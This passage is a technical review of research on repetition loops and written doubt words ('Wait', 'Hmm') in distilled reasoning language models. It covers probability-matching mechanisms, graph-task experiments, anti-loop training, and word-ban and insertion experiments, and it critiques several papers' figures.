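Pipis and colleagues' first mechanism follows from how supervised fine-tuning assigns probability. Suppose the teacher's traces contain *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In each, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and goes back with probability *p*. The student can't distinguish the situations, so in all of them it goes back with probability q₀ and takes the *n* forward steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ.

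Training minimises the average negative log-probability of what the teacher wrote, which here is

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)(log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, the ratios p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) must all equal the same constant μ. This gives q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). Adding them up gives 1/μ = 1, so μ is 1. The student goes back with probability *p*, exactly as often as the teacher, and gives each forward step only (1 − p)/n. This is the paper's Proposition 3.1.

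For example, suppose the correct step has probability 0.7 and going back has 0.3, but the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others. The student then splits the 0.7 evenly over five steps, giving each 0.14, while going back keeps its 0.3. Together, the five steps are still more likely than going back, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is going back. Even three indistinguishable steps would be enough, since each would get 0.23.

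Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", although the derivation does not involve weighing risks. The student matches the overall frequencies in its training data as well as it can, and the most frequent single action is the unhelpful one. The mechanism requires backtracking to be common in the training data. This may be why instruction-following models, whose training answers contain little backtracking, rarely loop.

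### The star graph

A step in a language model's proof spans many tokens and can be written in many ways, whereas a step in the graph task is a single token, the name of the next node. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, and five separate four-step paths lead from the root to different ends. The prompt gives the nodes random labels, lists the connections in scrambled order, and names one end as the goal. At each node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

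Only the choice at the root is hard. Everywhere else there is a single way forward, which the model can look up in the list. At the root, it has to work out which of five exits leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that Transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this and choose at chance level. If the 0.7 spreads over the five exits, a greedy student should go from the start to the root, jump back to the start, and repeat this forever.

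Pipis and colleagues trained a Transformer with 85 million parameters on two million such walks. At a low temperature of 0.2, it looped, jumping from the root back to the start about six times per walk on average, and it reached the goal in 19.8% of cases, about the 20% expected from guessing. With paths of only two steps, the same model learned the correct choice at the root, hardly looped, and was almost always right at every temperature. It could still jump back to the start in this version, so that option alone does not cause loops.

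Training fails on long paths, although the 85-million-parameter model is large enough to represent the solution. To test whether too little capacity has the same effect, Pipis and colleagues returned to the two-step paths, made the task slightly harder by using more node labels, and shrank the model. At temperature zero, the full 12-layer model never looped. A 2-layer model jumped from the root to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer model did so about 53 times. Among real models, small students also loop the most.

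The proposition predicts that the small models will jump back with the teacher's probability of 0.3, but during their own greedy walks the average probability at the root was 0.47 for the 2-layer model and 0.75 for the 1-layer model. Long loops count heavily in these averages, but weighting every walk equally still gives 0.36 and 0.53. Small models therefore seem to overlearn the easy action as well as underlearn the hard one. Pipis and colleagues suspect that they overlearn the jump because it is both common and simple, but have not tested this.

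### Returning to the same wrong choice

A second mechanism causes repetition even when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk takes one of the five exits at random, follows it to its end, and returns to the start if the end is not the goal. A perfect student would give each exit a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, giving about 0.21 to the exit it visited most.

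At a temperature of 1, an error this small makes no difference. Greedy decoding, however, always takes the top-ranked option, and the model ranked the same exit first on about 80% of consecutive visits to the root. Unrelated choices would agree about 20% of the time. The model therefore kept taking a path it had already found to be wrong, much as OpenThinker3-1.5B kept returning to the same error about the last digit.

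Pipis and colleagues removed these loops with a small change to the training walks. Once a walk had tried an exit, they lowered that exit's probability by a fixed margin and shared that amount among the untried exits. With a margin of 0.1, an exit tried on the first visit drops from 0.2 to 0.1 on the second, and the other four rise to 0.225 each. Agreement between consecutive first choices fell to 0%. With this margin, the greedy model reached the goal every time without entering any branch twice.

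The two mechanisms can also combine. In a larger graph with ten exits, the teacher took the correct exit with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the student can't distinguish the exits until it has tried one and returned. It then identifies that exit as a wrong one the teacher sometimes takes and gives it probability 0.125. It splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine exits, giving each about 0.097, so the wrong exit it just tried becomes the most likely choice. Pipis and colleagues suggest this may be why the trained model entered its most visited branch about 17 times per walk at temperature zero. Its accuracy was 15% at temperature zero and 80% at temperature 1.

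The figures above come from the latest version of the paper, which corrects the graph experiments in an earlier one. The earlier version reported that the model ranked the same exit first on 97% of consecutive visits, not 80%, and that a margin of 0.1 reduced this only to 62%. It also reported that the student's walks in the hard case, at temperature 1, were about four times the ideal length, while the corrected figure is about 2.7 times. The proposition has not changed, but the corrected results make the second mechanism look weaker and easier to fix.

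### Repetition makes more repetition likely

A loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts, which neither mechanism explains. In both OpenThinker3 traces, the probability of the most likely next token was unremarkable when the final loop began, then climbed towards 1. A model predicts text partly from patterns in what it has just written, and a passage it has already written ten times gives it a strong pattern to continue.

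A model can learn self-reinforcing repetition from very little training data. Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training walks with a walk that only looped between the start and the root. The student behaved as before early in a walk, but once it had looped for a while, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps from the root to the start rose from 6.2 to 33.5, and accuracy fell from 19.8% to 10%. Without the added walks, the probability of jumping back stayed level or drifted down. The training data of real models probably includes some endless loops, since web pages sometimes repeat the same text many times.

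*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes the effect using the model's chance of escaping the loop at each repetition. When that chance is close to zero, the loop is effectively locked for the rest of the token budget. A model with a 10% chance of escaping at each repetition has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of still looping after 50 repetitions, compared with about 95% if its chance of escaping is 0.1%.

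A trace can therefore contain a long run of "Wait" even when the model assigns a probability near 1 to the next token. That probability concerns only the wording, and the model can still lack a stable answer to the problem.

### What a higher temperature changes

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that model providers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1, partly to avoid loops. The table shows what such a setting can and can't do in the worked example. It applies the temperature formula to a student that gives probability 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of five forward steps, and to a perfect learner that gives 0.3 to going back and 0.7 to a single forward step.

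| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the correct step | Perfect learner takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

Raising the temperature gets the student out of the loop, but the student still cannot distinguish the correct step from four others. If every wrong choice leads back to the same decision, the student needs about seven attempts on average to take the correct step at temperature 1, while the perfect learner needs 1.4.

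The trained models behaved this way. In the hard version of the graph task at temperature 1, the student's walks were about 2.7 times as long as the teacher's. In the version with the random exits, where the student's errors were small, the lengths were almost identical, at 29.6 and 29.9 steps. Real students resemble the hard case, in that the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperature but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

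Software can also penalise repeated text as the model writes, but the model often needs to repeat an expression or a line of algebra in its reasoning. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found that DRY, a common penalty on repeated sequences, lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 percentage points.

### Does the explanation fit real models?

The graph task shows that these mechanisms can produce loops in a Transformer, but it doesn't show that they produce most of the loops in R1's students. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every step a real model could take or measure each one's probability. In the two traces, they could show only that the teacher gave more probability to useful continuations than the student did. Also, returning to the start never helps in the graph task, whereas rechecking real reasoning sometimes finds an error.

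*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) independently supports the effects of size and temperature with a different measure: the share of failed traces on AIME 2025 problems that resumed from a step the model had already rejected. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the share was 83% under greedy decoding and 48% with sampling. For the 7B model, it was 52% and 38%. Sampling therefore left much of this behaviour in place, including returns to old ideas in new words, which a search for repeated sequences would miss.

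Their mathematical analysis explains why such returns waste computation. Reconsidering helps a model when it identifies the earliest wrong step, because that rules out everything built on it. If the model rejects only the late steps, it can make exponentially many attempts without becoming any more likely to choose the correct first step. The student that kept deriving an impossible last digit did this, rejecting the conclusion each time but keeping the faulty equation.

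By contrast, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report no significant link between looping and either a model's size or whether it was distilled. They built 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes, and told the models not to skip any step. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. The table shows some of their results.

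| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.6% | 24.8% |

Duan and colleagues' conclusion fits the numerical loops, which are common in every kind of model, but it fits the statement loops poorly. Statement loops were rarer in larger models among both the R1 students and the Qwen3 models, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had about six times as many as QwQ-32B, which is the same size. Their best counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student of a later version of R1, which had fewer statement loops than Qwen3-8B, so distillation does not have to produce a model that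 loops. The four students of the original R1 looped far more than the newer one, but the table can't show whether the teacher, the training data or the underlying model made the difference.

Duan and colleagues explain how a loop develops. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they found that ideas began to recur before words did, and that "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the text started to repeat. Once it did, the model attended more and more to the latest tokens, which were themselves repetitions. This is compatible with Pipis and colleagues' explanation of why a model gets stuck at a hard step. The frequent use of "Wait" before a loop does not show that the word causes the loop, because a model that can't find the next step would probably write "Wait" more often and also start to repeat itself.

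Predicting or detecting loops can be useful whatever causes them. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It flagged 76% of statement loops, on average about 1,900 tokens before the repetition began, but also raised false alarms on 28% of the traces that didn't loop. Xie, Zhong and colleagues, in *Word Salad Chopper*, use a similar classifier to detect useless repetition as it happens, then cut it off and prompt the model to continue.

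### Training the loops away

If a student loops because it has not learned the teacher's hard steps, the most direct remedy is to teach it those steps. The plain-language summary of *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* suggests making the training examples easier for small models to learn from. In 2026, developers had more success with the narrower approach of training the model to avoid loops without teaching it anything new about the problems.

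Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, published in January 2026, reports how often a small model looped after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces lowered the rate only from 15.7% to 15.0%. The company then generated six responses to each prompt and, when any of them looped, trained the model to prefer the best response to a looping one. This lowered the rate to 4.3%. Reinforcement learning with a repetition penalty brought it down to 0.4%.

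The company's later method changes the choice of a single token. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, describes it in these steps:

1. Let the model write at low temperature and find passages that repeat at least four times in a row.
2. Mark the first token of the first repeat as rejected.
3. Take up to 20 other tokens that the model itself considered plausible at that point as preferred alternatives.
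4. Train the model to rank the alternatives above the rejected token, with a penalty for changing its scores for the rest of the vocabulary.

*Jais 3* gives the formula for the fourth step. If Δ is the score of an alternative minus the score of the rejected token, the loss for that alternative is log(1 + exp(2 − Δ)), multiplied by a weight that falls to zero as Δ reaches 2. When Δ is 2, the alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token at temperature 1. Training stops much earlier, when about 35% of the alternatives score higher than the rejected token, because Liquid AI found that longer training often created new loops.

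The method worked at every size the Jais developers tried. The table gives the share of looping responses, averaged over three temperatures up to 0.6.

| Jais 3 model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After single-token training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
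| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B (4B active) | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B (23B active) | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Liquid AI reports similar reductions, from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of its own 2.6-billion-parameter model and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks. Since the training contained no new mathematics or code, the models must already have been able to solve some of the problems on which they used to loop. In the worked example, the training lowers the 0.3 probability of going back until a forward step can become the most likely choice. The student then tries a forward step, although it still can't identify the correct one.

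In the same experiments, once the loops were gone, Liquid AI's two models did best at low temperature and worse near 1. Higher temperatures had looked better mainly because they prevented loops, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues' view that raising the temperature is a stopgap.

Liquid AI also counted which tokens most often began a loop in its own model. The most common was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So" at 4.5%, "Alternatively" at 3.2%, "Wait" at 2.6% and "But" at 2.5%. "Wait" therefore starts loops less often than its prominence in printed examples suggests. The count includes only the token at which the copying starts, so it leaves out any "Wait" in the middle of a loop.

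Removing repeated words does not always remove the underlying failure. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits that suppress word-for-word loops. On difficult factual questions, the edited models with 26 and 31 billion parameters mostly failed by correcting themselves endlessly in different words. The paper's explanation is that "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact". One model spent thousands of tokens revisiting the title of a single television episode and wrote that it was looping. A test for repeated sequences does not detect such traces.

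## Adding and removing words of doubt while the model is writing

Experimenters test how a written "Wait" affects the answer by changing the text as the model generates it, without changing the weights. They ban words of doubt, insert them, or end the trace early, then compare the answers with those the model gives without intervention. The results seem to conflict, because some models do almost as well without words of doubt, yet inserting them corrects some failed attempts.

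### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced NoWait, a method that bans a model from using certain words. They ran the reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and picked out the words it used most often to mark a turn in its reasoning. The printed list of 17 words includes "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", but also everyday words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". For each model, they collected every token that contains one of these words, removed accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and set the scores of the rest to a large negative number at every step, so the model has practically no chance of choosing them.

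The tests covered ten benchmarks: three mathematics competitions, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, four sets of questions about images and two about videos. The table shows accuracy in mathematics with and without the ban, averaged over five runs, and the range of reductions in length across the three competitions.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
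| *Trained with reinforcement learning* | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |
| *Distilled* | | | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 18–29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | 15–38% |
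| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 23–44% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | 19–38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 7–40% |

The models trained with reinforcement learning lost at most 2.2 points and gained up to 6. Some of the gain may come from the length limit, because a trace that reached 32,768 tokens counted as wrong and shorter traces were more likely to finish. These models depend far more on their reasoning as a whole than on the words of doubt in it. When Wang and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

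The ban did little harm to the distilled models' accuracy on the easiest competition, but lowered it by 5 to 9 points on AIME 2024 and 9 to 17 on AIME 2025. The tradeoff was especially poor for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by 8 points and token use by only 7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they copied, and that removing the words breaks this structure. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which presents a rival method, also warns that the ban can disrupt reasoning and lower accuracy. Its method lets the model write "Wait" and uses the word as a cue to check whether the trace already contains enough for an answer.

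The contrast between the two kinds of model is less clean than the table suggests. The Qwen3 students are smaller than Qwen3-32B, so size could explain part of it. All three also beat Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025 before the ban, by 3 to 11 points, which suggests that its starting score was unusually low. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 34.7% on AIME 2024 is well below the 52.1% that Kang and colleagues measured, perhaps because Wang and colleagues ran it without its usual prompt format. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B lost 6.1 points, more than two of the students did. (Qwen3-4B's reported gain of 23 points there is probably a misprint.)

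Accuracy also fell in all eight tests on images, which used two models trained with reinforcement learning. The traces were 21% to 60% shorter, and the largest drop in accuracy was from 34.8% to 27.5%. On video questions, one score fell by 1.9 points and the other barely changed.

The ban did not stop the models from checking their work. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded an impossible solution and verified its answer once. Without the ban, it derived the same algebra five times. Banned words could also reappear in another language. In a trace about a video of a pendulum, QvQ-72B-Preview wrote the Chinese for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" for "other" in the middle of English sentences. That trace had 445 tokens, compared with 2,119 without the ban, and Wang and colleagues praise it as more direct. But the trace only describes the video and then gives an answer, without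 working through the physics, so a reader can't tell how the model chose.

### Stopping the trace early

Another way to remove hesitation is to end the trace once the model seems to have an answer. The software inserts the marker that normally closes the reasoning, after which the model should write its final answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. One ends the trace when confidence in a trial answer is high enough, and the other when successive trial answers agree.

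Some models kept reasoning inside the answer and then wrote a second closing marker. Averaged over five benchmarks, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did this in 16% of cases with one method and 28% with the other, and QwQ-32B in 34% and 23%. The rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-14B were below 3%. None of the four did it when they ended the trace themselves.

The extra text looks like the reasoning that the stop cut off. In the affected AIME answers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B under the first method, the text before the second marker had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 "Waits", compared with 463 tokens and no "Waits" after it. Across benchmarks, the extra text tended to be longer when the stop removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67).

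Forbidding the second marker lengthened the model's average answer from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 69.4%. When the software instead wrote the beginning of a boxed answer right after the first marker, the average answer shrank to 136 tokens and accuracy was 74.2%. The difference matters for forced answering because a model that is free to write anything after the cut may draw on thousands of tokens of new reasoning.

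### Appending "Wait" to a finished trace

The best-known example of adding a word of doubt comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. When the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, the software replaced the closing marker with "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after the added "Wait" and found three.

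Adding two "Waits" raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 53.3%, and the best result was 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the full gain is two more correct answers. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words, each added twice. With "Hmm", the model scored the same as with "Wait" on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and solved one fewer problem on AIME. Forcing the model to continue with no added word lowered its score on MATH-500 from 93.0% to 90.2% and on GPQA-Diamond from 57.6% to 55.1%. Adding a word that prompts a check therefore seems to work better than extra length alone, but the choice of word matters little.

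Later tests were less encouraging. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1-32B switched back and forth between answers on some problems as the "Waits" accumulated. A user could end up with either answer, having no way to know when to stop. Wu also appended "Wait" to the finished responses of other models and sent the whole conversation back to them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% on AIME 2024 with zero, one or two "Waits", and kept its previous answer about 98% of the time. After the second "Wait", 56% of its responses repeated the previous one word for word.

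### Doubt with and without a visible error

A "Wait" added at the end comes after the model has done its own checking. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines doubt in the middle of a trace. It distinguishes reactive correction, in which the model responds to an explicit problem, from proactive correction, in which the model expresses doubt about a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. In an example of reactive correction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B calculated a negative length and wrote "Wait, negative length? That can't be." In an example of proactive correction, the same model wrote "Wait, maybe I'm getting confused" while correctly analysing a game.

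Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find traces that began with a mistake, recovered and reached the right answer, then counted how many corrections followed a visible error and how many were unprompted. Six Qwen models without reasoning training gave 4,800 responses each, and fewer than 1% of each model's responses recovered this way, nearly always after a visible error. The reasoning models produced hundreds of such traces, and 22% to 35% of their corrections were unprompted.

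Successful recoveries don't show how often a doubt is misplaced, so Kim and colleagues took 80 responses per model that contained an unprompted doubt and asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning just before the doubt was wrong.

| Model | Traces with a successful correction | Unprompted corrections | Unprompted doubts aimed at a real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 731 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
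| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 680 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 23.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 22.2% | 15.8% |

On average, only 24.4% of the unprompted doubts were about a real error. With about 80 responses per model, the figure for the 7B student is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, so its lead over the 32B student could be due to chance. More seriously, Kim and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning was wrong where the model expressed no doubt. If it was wrong 24% of the time there too, the doubts would carry no information about errors.

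They argue that even imprecise doubts are useful. In five of the models without reasoning training, GPT-5 judged that 58% of the wrong answers had broken down, for instance by repeating steps, inventing facts or drifting to another problem. One trace on an AIME problem was still restating the same identity at "Step 245". Such a model never identifies an error in what it has written, so nothing prompts a correction. A needless check usually only adds some tokens.

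Kim and colleagues also counted how often nine words of doubt appeared in the R1 students' traces. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model's count was 75% higher than the 14B model's for "Wait" and 235% higher for "perhaps". All the students used such words more on harder tests. They conclude that the words reflect the model's uncertainty. But the counts are totals, not adjusted for trace length, and smaller models and harder problems produce longer traces, so length could explain part of the difference.

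### Inserting a doubt into failed attempts

For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues collected wrong solutions from two models that rarely express doubt, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. They cut each solution off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue from there four times. In some runs they first inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right," while in the control runs they inserted nothing.

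Inserting a sentence of doubt recovered about 15% of the failed attempts, even though the sentence did not identify the mistake. Plain resampling also recovered some attempts when the cut came early, possibly before the mistake, but almost none when it came 90% of the way through the solution. The inserted sentences continued to work better than resampling, and their advantage grew with later cuts. Their wording again made little difference.

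The 15% is a recovery rate, not the gain over resampling, which varied with the position of the cut. Kim and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether one correct continuation out of four counted as a recovery. If it did, a success rate of only 4% per continuation would be enough, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 15%. The comparison with the control is fair in either case, because both had four tries.

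Kim and colleagues' experiment lacked two other comparisons. They inserted doubts only into wrong solutions, so they could not measure how many right answers the same sentence would make wrong. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro told a model to reconsider all its answers, nearly half as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Kim and colleagues also did not test a neutral sentence, such as "Let me continue." Many of the failed solutions were probably repeating themselves, and any new sentence might interrupt the repetition.

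### Does doubt have to be written down?

Kim and colleagues explain the recoveries with an argument about information. Suppose that, after writing the text s, the model has an internal assessment Z of how reliable its work is. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The model computes each new token from the text so far.
2. Z is not part of the text, so it can't influence what the model writes later. They call it "informationally inert".
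3. If the model writes a phrase v that reveals Z, such as "I'm not sure this is right", later tokens can respond to it.
4. Uncertainty about the answer Y then falls, or at least does not rise: H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s), where H is entropy.

The second step is wrong as it stands. Z has to influence at least the next token, or the model could never write v, and it can influence later tokens too. In a Transformer, every layer stores activations for each token and attends to them when it processes later tokens. If layer 20 forms an assessment at one token, layer 21 and those above it can use that assessment at every later token, whatever word the model wrote in between. The text does determine these activations, since the same model computes the same ones from the same text, but they can still affect what the model writes later.

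This also undermines the inequality. Because Z is a fixed function of s, it contains no information about Y, in the entropy sense, that s lacks. The phrase v comes from s and a random draw, so it can't add information about the correct answer either. It can add information about the answer the model will give, but becoming less uncertain about that answer means only that the model is settling on it, and it may be wrong. Writing can still help by making what the text already implies easier to use. It carries late results back to the early layers, as Korbak and colleagues explain, and a written "Wait" makes a check more likely.

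Koh and colleagues provide evidence that stored activations matter even when the text stays the same. They left the reasoning up to the forced stop unchanged and varied only how strongly later tokens attended to the inserted marker. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they added 4 to the marker's attention score in every layer, which multiplies its weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55. With the first stopping method, the share of answers in which the model resumed its reasoning fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer was about half as long. Because the marker is itself a written token, this shows that stored activations can affect later text, but not that they carry doubt the model hasn't written down.

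Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, come closer to testing doubt itself. They found a small set of features in a model's activations just before "wait" that raise or lower the word's probability. Changing many of these features also changed the reasoning that followed, for example by making the model start again, express uncertainty or double-check.

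Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional doubt is enough to reduce uncertainty. If uncertainty starts at H₀, the model writes a doubt word with probability at least ρ per token, and each doubt word lowers uncertainty by at least δ, then the expected number of tokens until uncertainty reaches a low level η is at most (H₀ − η)/(ρδ). With H₀ = 3 bits, η = 1, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 tokens. The proof is valid, but it assumes that every doubt word helps while uncertainty is high and that no other token increases uncertainty. A model that repeatedly writes "Wait" without making progress violates the first assumption.

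### Why the bans and the insertions seem to disagree

The NoWait result and Kim and colleagues' result can both be true. NoWait removes words of doubt from every attempt, including the many in which the model would have doubted a correct step, so many of the words it removes were unnecessary. Kim and colleagues inserted doubt only where they knew the answer was wrong, into models that hardly ever checked themselves. Wu's result is consistent with both, because an R1 student that has finished its answer has usually rechecked it already, and one more "Wait" adds little.

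Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in the distilled models R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B, and accuracy fell by about 10%. The models sometimes expressed the same doubts in other words, writing "hold on" for "wait", "It's possible that" for "maybe" and "On closer look" for "actually". Blocking words therefore can't show how well a model would do without expressing doubt at all.

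To prevent this workaround, Kim and colleagues changed the models' weights. They told each model to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned it on 800 of its correct traces. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024. For the original models, the paper reports the better score from two temperatures, so the table also gives their scores at temperature zero where the paper includes them.

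| Model | Before, better temperature | Before, temperature zero | After training without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0% | not given | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Every model got worse, but the losses are hard to attribute to the missing doubt. If Kim and colleagues tested the retrained models at temperature zero, as they did in their other training experiment, the 32B student's loss is 7 points, or two problems, rather than 37. Qwen3-8B-Base had corrected itself in only 22 of 4,800 responses, so it had little written doubt to lose, yet it went from solving four or five problems to solving one. Fine-tuning on 800 traces may itself have hurt the models. Training a control model on 800 of its own ordinary traces would show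 how much, but the paper reports no such control.

Training models on traces full of doubt words had mixed results. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on LIMO-v2, a public set of 800 traces in which "wait" appears 77 times per response on average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose up to 2.6-fold in Qwen2.5-7B and the two Qwen3 base models, but fell substantially in others. The models that got worse had given the doubt words very low probability before training. The models could also have learned from other features of the traces, so the gains can't be attributed to doubt alone.

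Kim and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning depends largely on expressing uncertainty. Kou and colleagues found models that improved through reinforcement learning without "wait". These models are a counterexample, because "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. A model can therefore learn to solve such problems without these expressions, even if a student model trained on traces full of them does worse when it loses them.

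## Training on hesitant and on confident traces

Researchers can also test what written doubt contributes by changing the traces a student model learns from. If doubt is useful, students trained on confident traces should solve fewer problems. They often do, but confident traces are also usually shorter, and developers tend to produce them by showing the solution to the model that writes them. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the missing doubt, the shorter text or the writing model's access to the solution.

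### Traces written with the solution in view

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as a correct solution, and the student copy learns to imitate the teacher without that information.

They first measured how the extra information changes the text. They picked 100 mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts, had the model solve them with four prompts, and counted how often ten doubt markers appeared. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

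| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The number of doubt markers fell 21-fold with the full solution, but their rate fell only threefold because the responses were much shorter. The second row is more surprising, because the model hedged almost as often as with no help, even though a solution without its trace normally still gives the main steps and the answer. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the information lost with the trace. The result also suggests that much of the hedging is habit, since it continued when the prompt contained a worked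 solution.

They then fine-tuned the same model on either 800 correct hesitant traces or 800 correct confident ones. The hesitant traces, written without help, averaged about 12,000 tokens, while the confident ones, written with access to the full solution, averaged about 2,000.

| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
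| After 800 hesitant traces | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| After 800 confident traces | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

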